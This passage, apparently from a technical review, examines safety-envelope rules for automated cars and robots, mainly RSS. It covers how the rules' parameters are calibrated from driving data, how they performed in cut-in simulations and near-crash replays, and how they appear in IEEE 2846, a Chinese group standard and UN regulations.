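| Rear car accelerates at up to 2.75 and brakes at 6 or more; front car brakes at up to 5 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
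| 5.5, 4 and 10 | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| 8.25, 2 and 15 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The same drivers violate RSS 20 or 902 times, depending on the assumptions. At 15 metres per second, the required gap grows from 3 metres in the top left corner to 287 metres in the bottom right. Neither extreme is realistic, since hardly any car can brake at 15 metres per second squared. But a response time of 2 seconds is ordinary for a human driver who has to reach full braking, and assuming it triples the number of violations even with the middle set of limits. Hekmatnejad and colleagues see the results as a reason for regulators to set the values.

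### Choosing values from recordings

Several groups have used recordings to calibrate, or choose, the RSS parameters. Many used data from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study. *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers* (Xu, Wang and colleagues), which Hasuo cites, used such data for cars following one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below 3 seconds.

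Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, found nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in 8,000 trips. They recreated the crossing conflicts, which were the most frequent and most serious, in a simulation and replaced the human-driven car with one that follows RSS. They then used a search algorithm to find parameter values that made the car as safe as possible without making it overcautious. With these values, the simulated car was safer than both the human drivers and a car with automatic emergency braking.

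The algorithm searches for values that give a good compromise in the selected conflicts, so the values it finds are not measurements of what people do and need not allow for behaviour that did not occur in those conflicts. An assumed limit that is too low can score well as long as nobody in the sample exceeded it.

The choice of events also affects calibration. Liu and colleagues selected only dangerous cut-ins, whereas most recorded driving is uneventful. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* used 6,146 episodes from Shanghai, of which 223 (3.6 per cent) were safety-critical. A calibration dominated by the other 96 per cent would favour short distances, because almost nothing goes wrong in those episodes.

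Some of the caution in RSS comes from assumptions about the ego vehicle, not other people. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* describes the original rules as overly conservative for Shanghai freeways, and one of its changes replaces the maximum acceleration in the distance formula. If the ego vehicle does not accelerate before it responds, the distance in the example at 30 metres per second falls from 83 metres to 71, with the same assumptions about the driver ahead.

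In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on driving data from Los Angeles. They used safe driving as well as safety-critical events so that they would not need large numbers of crashes. Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) has a similar project to find and validate representative values for a set of safety metrics in existing American recordings. Mobileye, which developed RSS, is a member of the institute, and Elli, one of the project's two experts, worked for Intel and Mobileye. Mobileye therefore has a part in choosing the values for RSS, and it has a commercial interest in values that let its cars keep up with traffic.

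Königshof, Oboril and colleagues analysed the RSS parameters for overtaking on German motorways in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (2022). Engineers can find limits for other road users in IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), which a standards working group compiled from regulations, standards and scientific publications.

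### Pedestrians, cyclists and riders

The campus recordings from Aachen contain 7,101 pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and 1,124 vehicles. Certad and colleagues counted 1,464 encounters in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car, or was about to, without a crosswalk or signal. In another 4,416, a pedestrian was beside the car's path and not expected to cross it. RSS allows the assumption that pedestrians will stay on the sidewalk where cars have priority, but that assumption would often have failed on this campus.

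The table compares the highest values among people who were crossing with those in the earlier examples.

| | Assumed in the examples | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s (robot proofs), 2.8 m/s (RSS, runner) | 8.2 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² (RSS, pedestrian) | 6.5 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Braking | 2 m/s² or more (RSS, pedestrian) | 3.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |

RSS would have to reserve 3.4 metres for a standing pedestrian, instead of 50 centimetres, if she could accelerate at 6.5 metres per second squared before reacting. For the robot moving at 1 metre per second, the passive-safety distance would rise from 1.70 metres to 9.7 metres if V, the bound on obstacle speed, were 8.2 metres per second. With that bound, the robot could accelerate in the corridor from the earlier examples only while moving slower than about 5 centimetres per second.

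These extremes need checking before they are used. A speed of 8.2 metres per second is almost 30 kilometres per hour, which is a sprint, and the person may have been a cyclist whom the software labelled as a pedestrian. The acceleration is even less certain. The drone took 25 pictures per second, so without smoothing, an error of half a centimetre in one picture produces an apparent acceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared.

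The highest recorded speed is also the wrong statistic for many robots. Setting V from a statistical range, as Mitsch and colleagues suggested, requires the whole distribution of speeds. People crossing a road probably hurry more than people in a hospital corridor, so the measurements should come from the building where the robot will work.

The recorded paths matter more for RSS than for the robot proofs, because the robot proofs allow for movement in any direction. Pedestrians deviated sideways by up to 6.2 metres as they crossed, and a person who strays that far may leave the route that an RSS car has planned for.

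Passive friendly safety and the RSS rules for pedestrians also need a lower limit for braking, the deceleration that the other person can be relied on to manage. Ordinary recordings cannot provide this limit because they include people who slow down gently when they have no need to stop. The gentlest slowing among the pedestrians in Aachen was 0.0001 metres per second squared, which is almost imperceptible.

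To measure that limit, people have to stop as hard as they can. Terranova, Liu and colleagues had 40 frequent riders of small vehicles brake and swerve on a test track as if in an emergency. They rode both electric and conventional vehicles, and some also took the role of running pedestrians. Electric power significantly affected a vehicle's performance, so engineers cannot assume that a limit measured on ordinary bicycles applies to electric ones. In other field trials, e-scooters braked less effectively than bicycles. For a rider at 5 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared instead of 4 doubles the stopping distance from 3.1 metres to 6.3, and a robot designed to guarantee the rider room to stop must allow for the difference. The 40 riders were experienced and expected to brake, so a surprised beginner may need more room.

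### Behaviour too rare to record

Some planners replace fixed bounds with a statistical model of other drivers. They use the model to compute a region that another car has only a small probability of leaving, and stay clear of it. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) compared the usual models with highD, a set of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. At probabilities of one in a hundred million or less, which the paper treats as critical for safety, the models failed to capture how people drive.

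Even if none of the 110,000 vehicles had left the predicted region, and each counted as an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as one in 37,000 at 95 per cent confidence, about 2,700 times the target. To confirm the target at that confidence level, researchers would have to record about 300 million vehicles with none leaving the region.

A fixed bound avoids the statistical model, but recordings can only show that the bound is too low, not that it is high enough. A physical limit mostly solves this problem for braking, because tyres on an ordinary road cannot slow a car at much more than 10 metres per second squared. Physics sets no comparable limit on how closely a driver will cut in front of another car or when a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

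## Controlled tests: simulation, reconstructed near-crashes and physical trials

Recordings of human driving do not show what a car that obeys a safety envelope would have done in the driver's place. Researchers can test this by putting such a car in situations they control. Most have done so in simulation, sometimes using the paths of vehicles in real near-crashes, and a few have used real machines.

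### Mobileye's check against a crash catalogue

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies RSS to 37 situations that lead to crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compiled the list from 2004 crash records, and the situations on it account for about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye wanted to show that whenever a driver's response is proper under RSS, a human judge would also consider it proper.

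The check consists of arguments in words and diagrams. Mobileye reports no simulation and no measurements from actual crashes. It groups the situations by road geometry and decides who would be responsible in each group. It leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as those in which a driver loses control.

Some verdicts follow directly from the definitions. For example, when a car hits the one ahead, Mobileye blames the rear driver, on the assumption that the front car braked no harder than its limit.

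The junction cases are more informative. Suppose a driver ignores a stop sign and pulls out while a car on the main road still has room to stop, but that car fails to stop. Under RSS, only the driver on the main road is at fault. Mobileye concedes that people would often also blame the driver who ignored the sign. An automated car that pulled out this way would therefore be blameless under RSS, though people would often blame it. Mobileye argues that RSS never excuses an automated car that people would blame, because an automated car on the main road will brake, but this doesn't cover an automated car that pulls out.

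The document also repeats the 15-metre safe distance for a running pedestrian, which should be about 5 metres. Simulating that example would probably have exposed the mistake. The exercise shows that the rules can be used to judge common kinds of crash, but it does not show how many crashes they would prevent. Mobileye was also assessing its own rules.

### RSS as software

To test RSS in a simulator or a car, engineers need it as a program. Intel publishes an open-source library called *ad-rss-lib*, which Gassmann, Oboril and colleagues described in 2019. Weast, in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, shows where it fits into an automated car:

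1. The car's own software turns sensor data into a description of the road and everyone on it.
2. The library splits this description into situations, each with the ego vehicle and one other road user.
3. It checks every situation and combines the required responses into a single set of restrictions.
4. The car's software applies these restrictions to the planner's commands before they reach the brakes and steering.

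The library thus makes the decisions of a shield, while the car's manufacturer has to build the parts that supply its input and carry out its decisions. Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* likewise requires the user to provide the input. The version that Weast announced covered traffic in the same and opposite directions, roads with several lanes, and junctions, but Weast did not list the rule about limited visibility.

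The open-source driving simulator CARLA includes the library. According to CARLA's *RSS Sensor* page, one component analyses the situation and another restricts the vehicle's commands, and the feature is still a work in progress. A simulator has the exact position of every vehicle, so a simulated test can reveal faults in the rules or the code but not in the car's perception, unless researchers add sensor errors.

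### Four ways to react to a cut-in

The most detailed comparison of RSS with other rules concerns cut-ins, which human drivers often perform with too little room. The comparison arose from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways. The regulation uses the performance of a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark, which requires defining what such a driver can do. The regulation contains a formula for cut-ins and two driver models.

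The formula compares the time to collision with the time needed to brake. If the ego vehicle approaches the other at a closing speed w and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by w²/12 before their speeds match. Dividing this by w and adding a delay of 0.35 seconds gives the rule that the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

w/12 + 0.35 seconds.

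For a car at 60 kilometres per hour and a vehicle that cuts in at 10, this is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres.

In the careful-driver model, the simulated driver does not respond to another vehicle until that vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking starts only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and it builds up to 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds.

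These delays are the same however fast the other vehicle moves sideways, so a faster one gets further across before the simulated driver can start to brake. For example, a vehicle 1.8 metres wide might start in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 0.1 metres across the lane marking by the time the driver can start to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres across and already in the ego vehicle's path.

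The fuzzy safety model predicts where the other vehicle is going. It reacts if that vehicle is ahead, is moving toward the ego vehicle's lane, and would get there before the ego vehicle has passed. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no test with a degree between 0 and 1, which determines how hard the model brakes.

The model finds the degree by calculating two following distances, much as RSS does, assuming that the other vehicle brakes at 7 m/s². The longer distance is enough if the ego vehicle brakes comfortably, and the shorter one is enough if it brakes at 6 m/s². The model does nothing beyond the longer distance, brakes at the comfortable rate at the shorter one, and brakes proportionally in between. If a second calculation shows that a collision is imminent at the current speeds, the braking can rise to 6 m/s².

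Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared all of these with RSS in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. They work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, and had designed the fuzzy model. The table shows how each rule works in their simulations.

| Rule | Reacts when | Delay | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | the other vehicle is 0.3 m inside the lane and the time to collision is too short | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
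| Careful-driver model | the other vehicle has left the middle of its lane and the time to collision is below 2 s | perception, then 0.75 s | up to 7.6 m/s² |
| Fuzzy model | the paths are about to cross and the gap is short | 0.75 s | 0 to 6 m/s², depending on the danger |
| RSS | the distances along and across the lane are both unsafe | 0.75 s | up to 7.6 m/s² |

Settings differ slightly between studies. Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared, while *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the regulation's value as 4. They also model the careful driver's perception as a further 0.72 metres of sideways movement instead of 0.4 seconds. These two measures are equivalent only if the other vehicle moves sideways at 1.8 metres per second.

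RSS and the fuzzy model respond differently, for example, when a vehicle cuts in 75 metres ahead at 25 metres per second while the ego vehicle is travelling at 30. With comfortable braking set at 4 metres per second squared, the fuzzy model brakes at about 2. With the JRC's values, the RSS distance is 58 metres, so the RSS car keeps its speed until the gap has shrunk to that distance and then brakes hard.

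### What the JRC found

Mattas and colleagues first simulated cut-ins with many combinations of speed, gap and sideways movement. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided collisions that the other two did not, mainly when a vehicle moved in slowly from far ahead, because they reacted before the situation became an emergency. RSS prevented a few more collisions than the fuzzy model because it braked harder.

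But in some cases only the RSS car crashed. In these cases the other vehicle was close, much slower, and drifting over gradually. A car that kept its speed would have passed before the other vehicle reached its path, but the RSS car braked and was still alongside. Suppose a car at 60 kilometres per hour approaches a vehicle 20 metres ahead that is moving at 10 kilometres per hour, with a sideways gap of 1.6 metres between them. The slower vehicle drifts over at half a metre per second, closing the gap in 3.2 seconds. If both are 4.5 metres long, the faster car gets past in 2.1 seconds without braking. If it brakes as the simulated RSS car does, it slows to the other vehicle's speed while still beside it, and they collide.

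This does not contradict the RSS proofs, which assume that the drifting driver stops moving sideways. In this case, the additional duty to restore a safe following distance makes the outcome worse, because it causes the braking that leads to the collision.

The researchers then selected 99 severe cut-ins from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. In each, the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. They replaced the driver behind with each rule in turn. No collision occurred in the recordings, so any rule that led to a crash did worse than the human driver it replaced. To measure needless braking, they used 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in adjacent lanes throughout.

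| Rule | Collisions in 99 severe cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0 | 786 (0.3%) |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 (6.5%) |
| Careful-driver model | 9 | 3 |
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |

In the cases where the careful-driver model or the formula crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. They anticipated the cut-in and slowed down early. A rule that brakes only in an emergency cannot do this, however hard it brakes.

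The last column counts how often each rule braked, but not how hard. The fuzzy model mostly braked gently, and it braked hard less often than the human drivers did. RSS braked hard whenever it braked, and once slowed the car by 25 metres per second. Mattas and colleagues expect such braking to surprise other drivers, and it could endanger anyone following closely.

This is better evidence for RSS than Mobileye's own check, because the JRC has a competing model and still found that RSS had no collisions in the severe cut-ins. With 99 cases, however, the true collision rate could be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. How often RSS braked needlessly depends on its parameter values, which the researchers did not calibrate. They assumed that both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared. The values used in the earlier examples would increase the safe distance for a car at 30 metres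 per second behind one at 25 from 58 metres to 100, so RSS would probably have braked needlessly more often.

The JRC has since tested the fuzzy model's other use, sorting cut-ins by difficulty so that a testing authority can choose demanding ones. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) concluded from a test campaign that the sorting works. Five of the eight researchers had helped develop the model.

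### Collisions and traffic flow

Mattas and colleagues also simulated a car ahead that brakes sharply. The careful-driver and fuzzy models avoided every collision. RSS had a few collisions at very high speeds when the car ahead braked much harder than the assumed 6 metres per second squared. A higher assumed limit would have prevented them but also required a longer gap.

The gap determines how many cars a lane can carry. A car that follows at exactly the RSS distance breaks the rule as soon as the car ahead brakes even slightly. The JRC's simulated car therefore keeps enough extra room for the car ahead to brake at its limit for one full response time before the distance becomes unsafe. The table applies this to a lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 metres per second.

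| Assumed values | RSS distance | Cars per hour | With the extra room | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRC: response time 0.75 s, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, front car at no more than 6 | 35 m | 2,700 | 58 m | 1,730 |
| Earlier examples: 0.5 s, 4 and 8 | 83 m | 1,220 | 98 m | 1,050 |

For comparison, a lane of cars that keep a two-second gap carries about 1,660 cars per hour. With the JRC's values, RSS traffic would flow at about the same rate, but the cars would be less protected against hard braking ahead. The more cautious values would cut the lane's capacity by more than a third. The calculation leaves out lane changes, which would probably reduce the flow further because drivers would move into the longer gaps.

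Another of the JRC's simulations tested the RSS assumption that the driver ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front. The car ahead suddenly left the lane and revealed a stationary vehicle. RSS and both driver models always stopped in time at 60 kilometres per hour, but all three had some collisions at motorway speeds. Anticipation did not help, because the obstacle was hidden until the car ahead moved away.

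### Near-crashes with a different driver

Drivers in ordinary traffic rarely come close to their limits, so recordings like highD provide little evidence about emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) instead used near-crashes to test the two driver models that the JRC had compared with RSS. It did not test RSS itself.

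The cases come from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. A search of its database returned 685 critical cut-ins, only three of which ended in a crash. Researchers discarded cases for reasons that included poor data, a distracted driver, or a driver who steered instead of braking. This left 38 of the cases they reviewed. They reconstructed the other vehicle's path by marking it by hand in the video.

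They then removed the real driver's reaction by having the simulated car keep its speed from the moment the driver had begun to brake, while the other vehicle followed its original path. This led to a collision in 24 of the 38 cases. Finally, they used each driver model to control the braking.

| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
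| Braked later | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The careful-driver model collided in three cases where the real drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, which is when the model's fixed delays do the most harm. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model does not behave like a competent and careful driver in a near-crash.

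The fuzzy model had the opposite fault. It braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five cases, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. It often responded to small sideways movements long before the lane change began.

Both faults matter when a regulator uses the models to decide which collisions a human could have prevented. With the careful-driver model, the regulator would excuse an automated car for collisions that real drivers avoid. The fuzzy model might brake for a slight drift and so avoid a collision from a sudden cut-in a second later, even though no careful person could have avoided it. A regulator that relied on the fuzzy model would then demand more of the automated car than of a human.

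The selection of cases favours the human drivers, because it includes only near-crashes, where the driver avoided a collision, and leaves out drivers who crashed in similar situations. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were younger than 35, and inexperienced drivers tend to notice hazards later. Swedish public agencies and industry partners funded the project, and Volvo Cars was among the funders of Markkula's work.

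### Crashes that drivers did not avoid

In a master's thesis at Chalmers, *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, Solin (2025) replayed 48 real crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database and classed 13 as frontal. In most of the other 35, the vehicle changing lanes never got in front of the ego vehicle.

The careful-driver model avoided 5 of the 13 frontal crashes. The fuzzy model avoided 9 of 11, not counting two in which it had started to brake well before the cut-in. Solin also built an idealised driver that reacts sooner and brakes harder than any real one could, and all but one version of it avoided all 13. The samples are too small for precise rates, but the difference between the careful-driver and fuzzy models agrees with the results from Chalmers and the JRC.

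Neither model avoided any of the other 35 crashes, because both respond only to vehicles ahead. The idealised driver with the strongest brakes avoided 26 of them, so braking can often help even when the other vehicle is alongside. The main RSS rule for this situation does not require a car that is driving straight to do anything. A car that follows only this rule is therefore not responsible for such a crash, even though it could often have prevented the crash.

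Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) allowed one of the regulation's models to change lanes to escape. This made the benchmark more demanding, especially when a car approaches a much slower one from behind.

Replaying real events also has limits, because the other vehicle follows its recorded path even if the simulated car brakes early, whereas a real driver might have noticed and changed course. Many researchers therefore create artificial crashes by altering recordings of uneventful driving. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, found that such crashes can be less severe than real ones and lead to wrong estimates of how much a safety system helps. The result can also depend on how engineers describe a situation in numbers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used RSS and the three rules from the regulation as example systems to show that this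 choice affects some systems more than others.

### Trials with real vehicles

The simplest physical test measures how hard a car can brake. Weast collected published stopping distances for six cars and calculated their average braking rates.

| Car | Average braking |
|---|---|
| Porsche 911 GT3 (2018) | 12.6 m/s² |
| Corvette Z06 (2018) | 12.5 m/s² |
| Mazda CX-5 (2016) | 10.2 m/s² |
| Jeep Cherokee (2016) | 9.7 m/s² |
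| Ford F-150 (2015) | 8.8 m/s² |
| Honda Civic (1996) | 8.2 m/s² |

All six can brake harder than the 8 metres per second squared that the RSS examples allow for the car in front. Three exceed 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), so a bound of 1 g does not cover every car. Allowing for the Porsche's braking would raise the following distance at 30 metres per second from 83 metres to 104. Weast puts the difference in stopping distance between the Porsche and the Civic at 13 metres, but the Porsche braked from a slightly higher speed. From the same speed, the difference would be about 15 metres.

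Testing a complete envelope on the road is harder. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich developed a check that runs while the car drives. The check, described in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), calculates the areas that other road users could reach, leaving out behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash. The car may follow a planned path only if the path stays clear of those areas and the car has a safe fallback.

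In 2020 Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The automated car made only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This shows the check can correct a very poor planner in realistic situations. But the people in the recordings could not react to the automated car, and the researchers were testing their own method.

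The main practical problem for the robot proofs is getting from a theorem to a working machine. In 2018 Bohrer and colleagues in Platzer's group presented VeriPhy, a tool that translates a proved model and its monitor into machine code and proves that the guarantee still holds after translation. The proof covers rounding, which Strauss and Mitsch left out of their Python translation. The group ran the resulting code on an ordinary commercial robot. In a later study, they used VeriPhy to build a monitor for robots that follow a series of waypoints. They found that the model's physical assumptions held in practice, but that a robot had to give up some performance to comply with them. These trials test the robot's arithmetic, timing and motion, but not the limits that the passive-safety proof places on people.

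### Robots in crowds

Crowds are the hardest place for a robot to keep to a safety envelope, because someone may be close by in every direction. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing-robot problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person's movements would not solve it. People get through a crowd by making room for one another, so a robot also has to count on some cooperation.

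Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs with a robot among people in a university cafeteria. A planner that modelled people as cooperating with the robot did about as well as a person steering it by remote control, at densities up to almost 0.8 people per square metre. A planner without this assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner based on the dynamic window, the method on which the robot proofs are modelled, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

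The passive-safety test would leave a robot almost no freedom to move in such a crowd. If people are spread at random at 0.55 per square metre, the centre of the nearest person is on average 0.67 metres from the centre of the robot. If the robot and the person are each half a metre wide, the gap between them is 17 centimetres. The robot from the worked example could then accelerate only below about 6 centimetres per second. It could go faster if it assumed that people would step aside, but the proof would not cover anyone who didn't.

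## Adoption in standards, law and products

Standards bodies, governments and companies have adopted different parts of the safety envelope. An international standard now requires developers to consider stated limits on how other road users will behave. The RSS formulas are the basis of a Chinese industry standard and, according to Mobileye, of its own driving systems. Few official documents give numbers for the limits, and no major law on automated driving requires manufacturers to use RSS. Machinery standards, by contrast, have contained a fixed human walking speed for decades but do not include a proof.

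### How a standard that began with RSS became neutral

In December 2019, Intel announced that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, had approved the IEEE 2846 project and put Intel's Jack Weast in charge. According to the announcement, reprinted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance as *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, the project would produce a mathematical model of safe decisions that anyone could verify, along with tools for testing whether a vehicle conformed. Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point.

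By the middle of 2020, IEEE (2020) reported, the working group had rewritten its project request so that the standard would describe the minimum assumptions that any safety model must consider. Employees of Waymo and Uber had joined Weast as officers. One task force was comparing RSS with other models, including NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, to find out what they had in common. In the version published in April 2022, only the assumptions are binding, while the models' shared features and the methods of checking conformance are included for information.

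The group's membership is a likely reason for the change. Weast told Fierce Electronics, in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, that about 30 organisations took part, with one vote each. They included Waymo, Zoox, Ford and NVIDIA, and several had their own safety models. Such companies could agree that a following car must assume something about how hard the car ahead will brake, but they had little reason to vote for a competitor's formula for acting on that assumption.

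Intel and Mobileye are no longer voting members. In May, IEEE (2026) listed eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. The interim chair works for Waymo.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The working group went through common driving scenarios and asked which properties of each kind of road user's movement matter for safety. An overview by IEEE (2022), written shortly before the standard's publication, gives examples of the resulting assumptions.

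| Scenario | Limits the safety model must consider |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Their hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | Their highest sideways speed and acceleration, and longest response time |
| Driving with someone ahead and someone behind | For the one behind: highest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction and longest response time |
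| Oncoming road user whose path crosses the ego vehicle's | Highest acceleration and gentlest braking |
| Intersection with everyone in view | Hardest and gentlest braking, fastest change of direction and longest response time |
| Intersection with hidden road users | Hardest braking, highest acceleration and fastest change of direction |

The table lists all four limits used in the RSS formula for following distance, but the standard does not combine them into a distance.

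IEEE 2846 treats pedestrians differently from both the robot proofs and RSS. It includes a limit on how fast a person can turn, whereas the robot proofs allow a person to reverse direction instantly. Its scenario also explicitly includes people who cross against the signal, while RSS lets a car assume that a pedestrian facing a red light will stay on the sidewalk.

The standard expresses its limits as symbols, without numerical values. For example, a developer must consider a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but the standard does not set a figure such as 8 metres per second squared. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves such refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The standard also does not specify how the assumptions should depend on where a vehicle operates and how it is meant to behave.

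The standard also does not prescribe what the ego vehicle must do. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that vehicles which conform to it may therefore not be safe around each other. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, while another lets its cars brake at 10. Both could conform, but the two cars in the earlier example, travelling at 30 metres per second, crashed with these values. RSS avoids this problem among cars that obey it, because it also limits how hard a car may brake when another vehicle is close behind.

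Several scenarios in the IEEE standard apply only while the ego vehicle can avoid a collision without an emergency manoeuvre. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that conformance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard suggests ways to check conformance, ranging from formal proof to driving on public roads, but gives no criteria for passing or failing. One suggested method is a monitor that checks each planned path against the standard's assumptions, much like a shield.

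### Where the numbers come from

In January 2022, the working group knew of only two precedents in existing regulations for its assumptions. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow a manufacturer to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the RSS example at 30 metres per second, this assumption would lengthen the following distance from 83 metres to 94.

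The group's other precedent is weaker because it concerns the automated car's own braking. UN Regulation 157 classes any braking by the lane-keeping system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The group read this figure as the limit of foreseeable braking, but the car ahead can brake much harder.

To help developers find values, the group reviewed 30 technical documents on how people move. The reported pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. The robot in the earlier worked example drives at 1 metre per second. If pedestrians are assumed to move no faster than 1.8 metres per second, the fastest walk in one laboratory study, the robot's passive-safety distance is 2.6 metres. An assumed maximum of 12.4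 gives 14.2 metres, and developers cannot determine from a literature review which maximum is reasonable.

IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, describes how to choose values for a safety model. Under the plan outlined in IEEE (2023), a developer first identifies the relevant scenarios and road users, then decides which assumptions hold. The developer updates these assumptions as the situation changes, for example when a pedestrian who might have stepped off the kerb does so. Finally, the developer chooses values and validates them against performance targets. According to IEEE (2025), this last step includes examining how the safety model behaves with the chosen values.

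That step can expose a bad value. For example, Certad and colleagues used the method of the 2022 standard and obtained a limit of 2.0 metres per second squared on the front car's braking. With that limit and the other values used earlier, the RSS formula gives a following distance of zero for two cars at 50 kilometres per hour, so a developer would notice that the limit is too low. Two companies with different performance targets could still follow IEEE 3321 and arrive at different distances.

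An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds lane changes, merging lanes, more types of road user, and guidance on combining simple scenarios into complex ones. Covering lane changes fills an important gap, because drivers in the recordings of motorway traffic often cut in with too little room. Like the original, the amendment does not prescribe how an automated vehicle should respond. In May 2026, IEEE was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the final text that summer. It now lists the amendment with the active standard.

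### China's standard

China's T/ITS 0116-2019, which sets technical requirements for the safety of automated vehicles' decisions, is much closer to RSS than the IEEE standard is. According to Mobileye, the Chinese standard uses RSS as the basis for defining the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. These are the central concepts of the 2017 RSS paper, so the Chinese standard adopted the structure of RSS, which the IEEE group decided not to do.

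The China ITS Industry Alliance published the standard, though Mobileye attributes it to "the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market". The T in its number marks it as what Chinese law calls a group standard, which an association issues and companies adopt voluntarily. A manufacturer can therefore sell an automated car in China without following the standard, unless a regulation or contract refers to it.

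### The careful driver as a legal benchmark

Lawmakers have mostly required automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, rather than listing what the cars may assume about other road users.

Regulation 157 introduced this benchmark for lane-keeping systems, with the driver models that the JRC and others tested in simulation. It also sets a minimum following distance based on a time gap, which rises from 1 second at 7 kilometres per hour to 1.6 seconds at 60. At 60 kilometres per hour, the gap amounts to about 27 metres, whereas RSS would require about 33 metres with the values used earlier. The regulation's rule has no term for how hard either car can brake, so nobody can use it to prove that the rear car will stop in time.

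In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving as two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The dates probably refer to different texts, because UN Regulations usually take effect about half a year after adoption.

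Neither text contains an RSS distance. The draft of the global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform after sale. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its safety case, but an authority would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions were reasonable.

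The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, supported adoption but objected to this clause. It argued that an absolute ban does not account for unpredictable behaviour by others or the physics of stopping. It also argued that nobody can yet measure what "a competent and careful human driver" would do.

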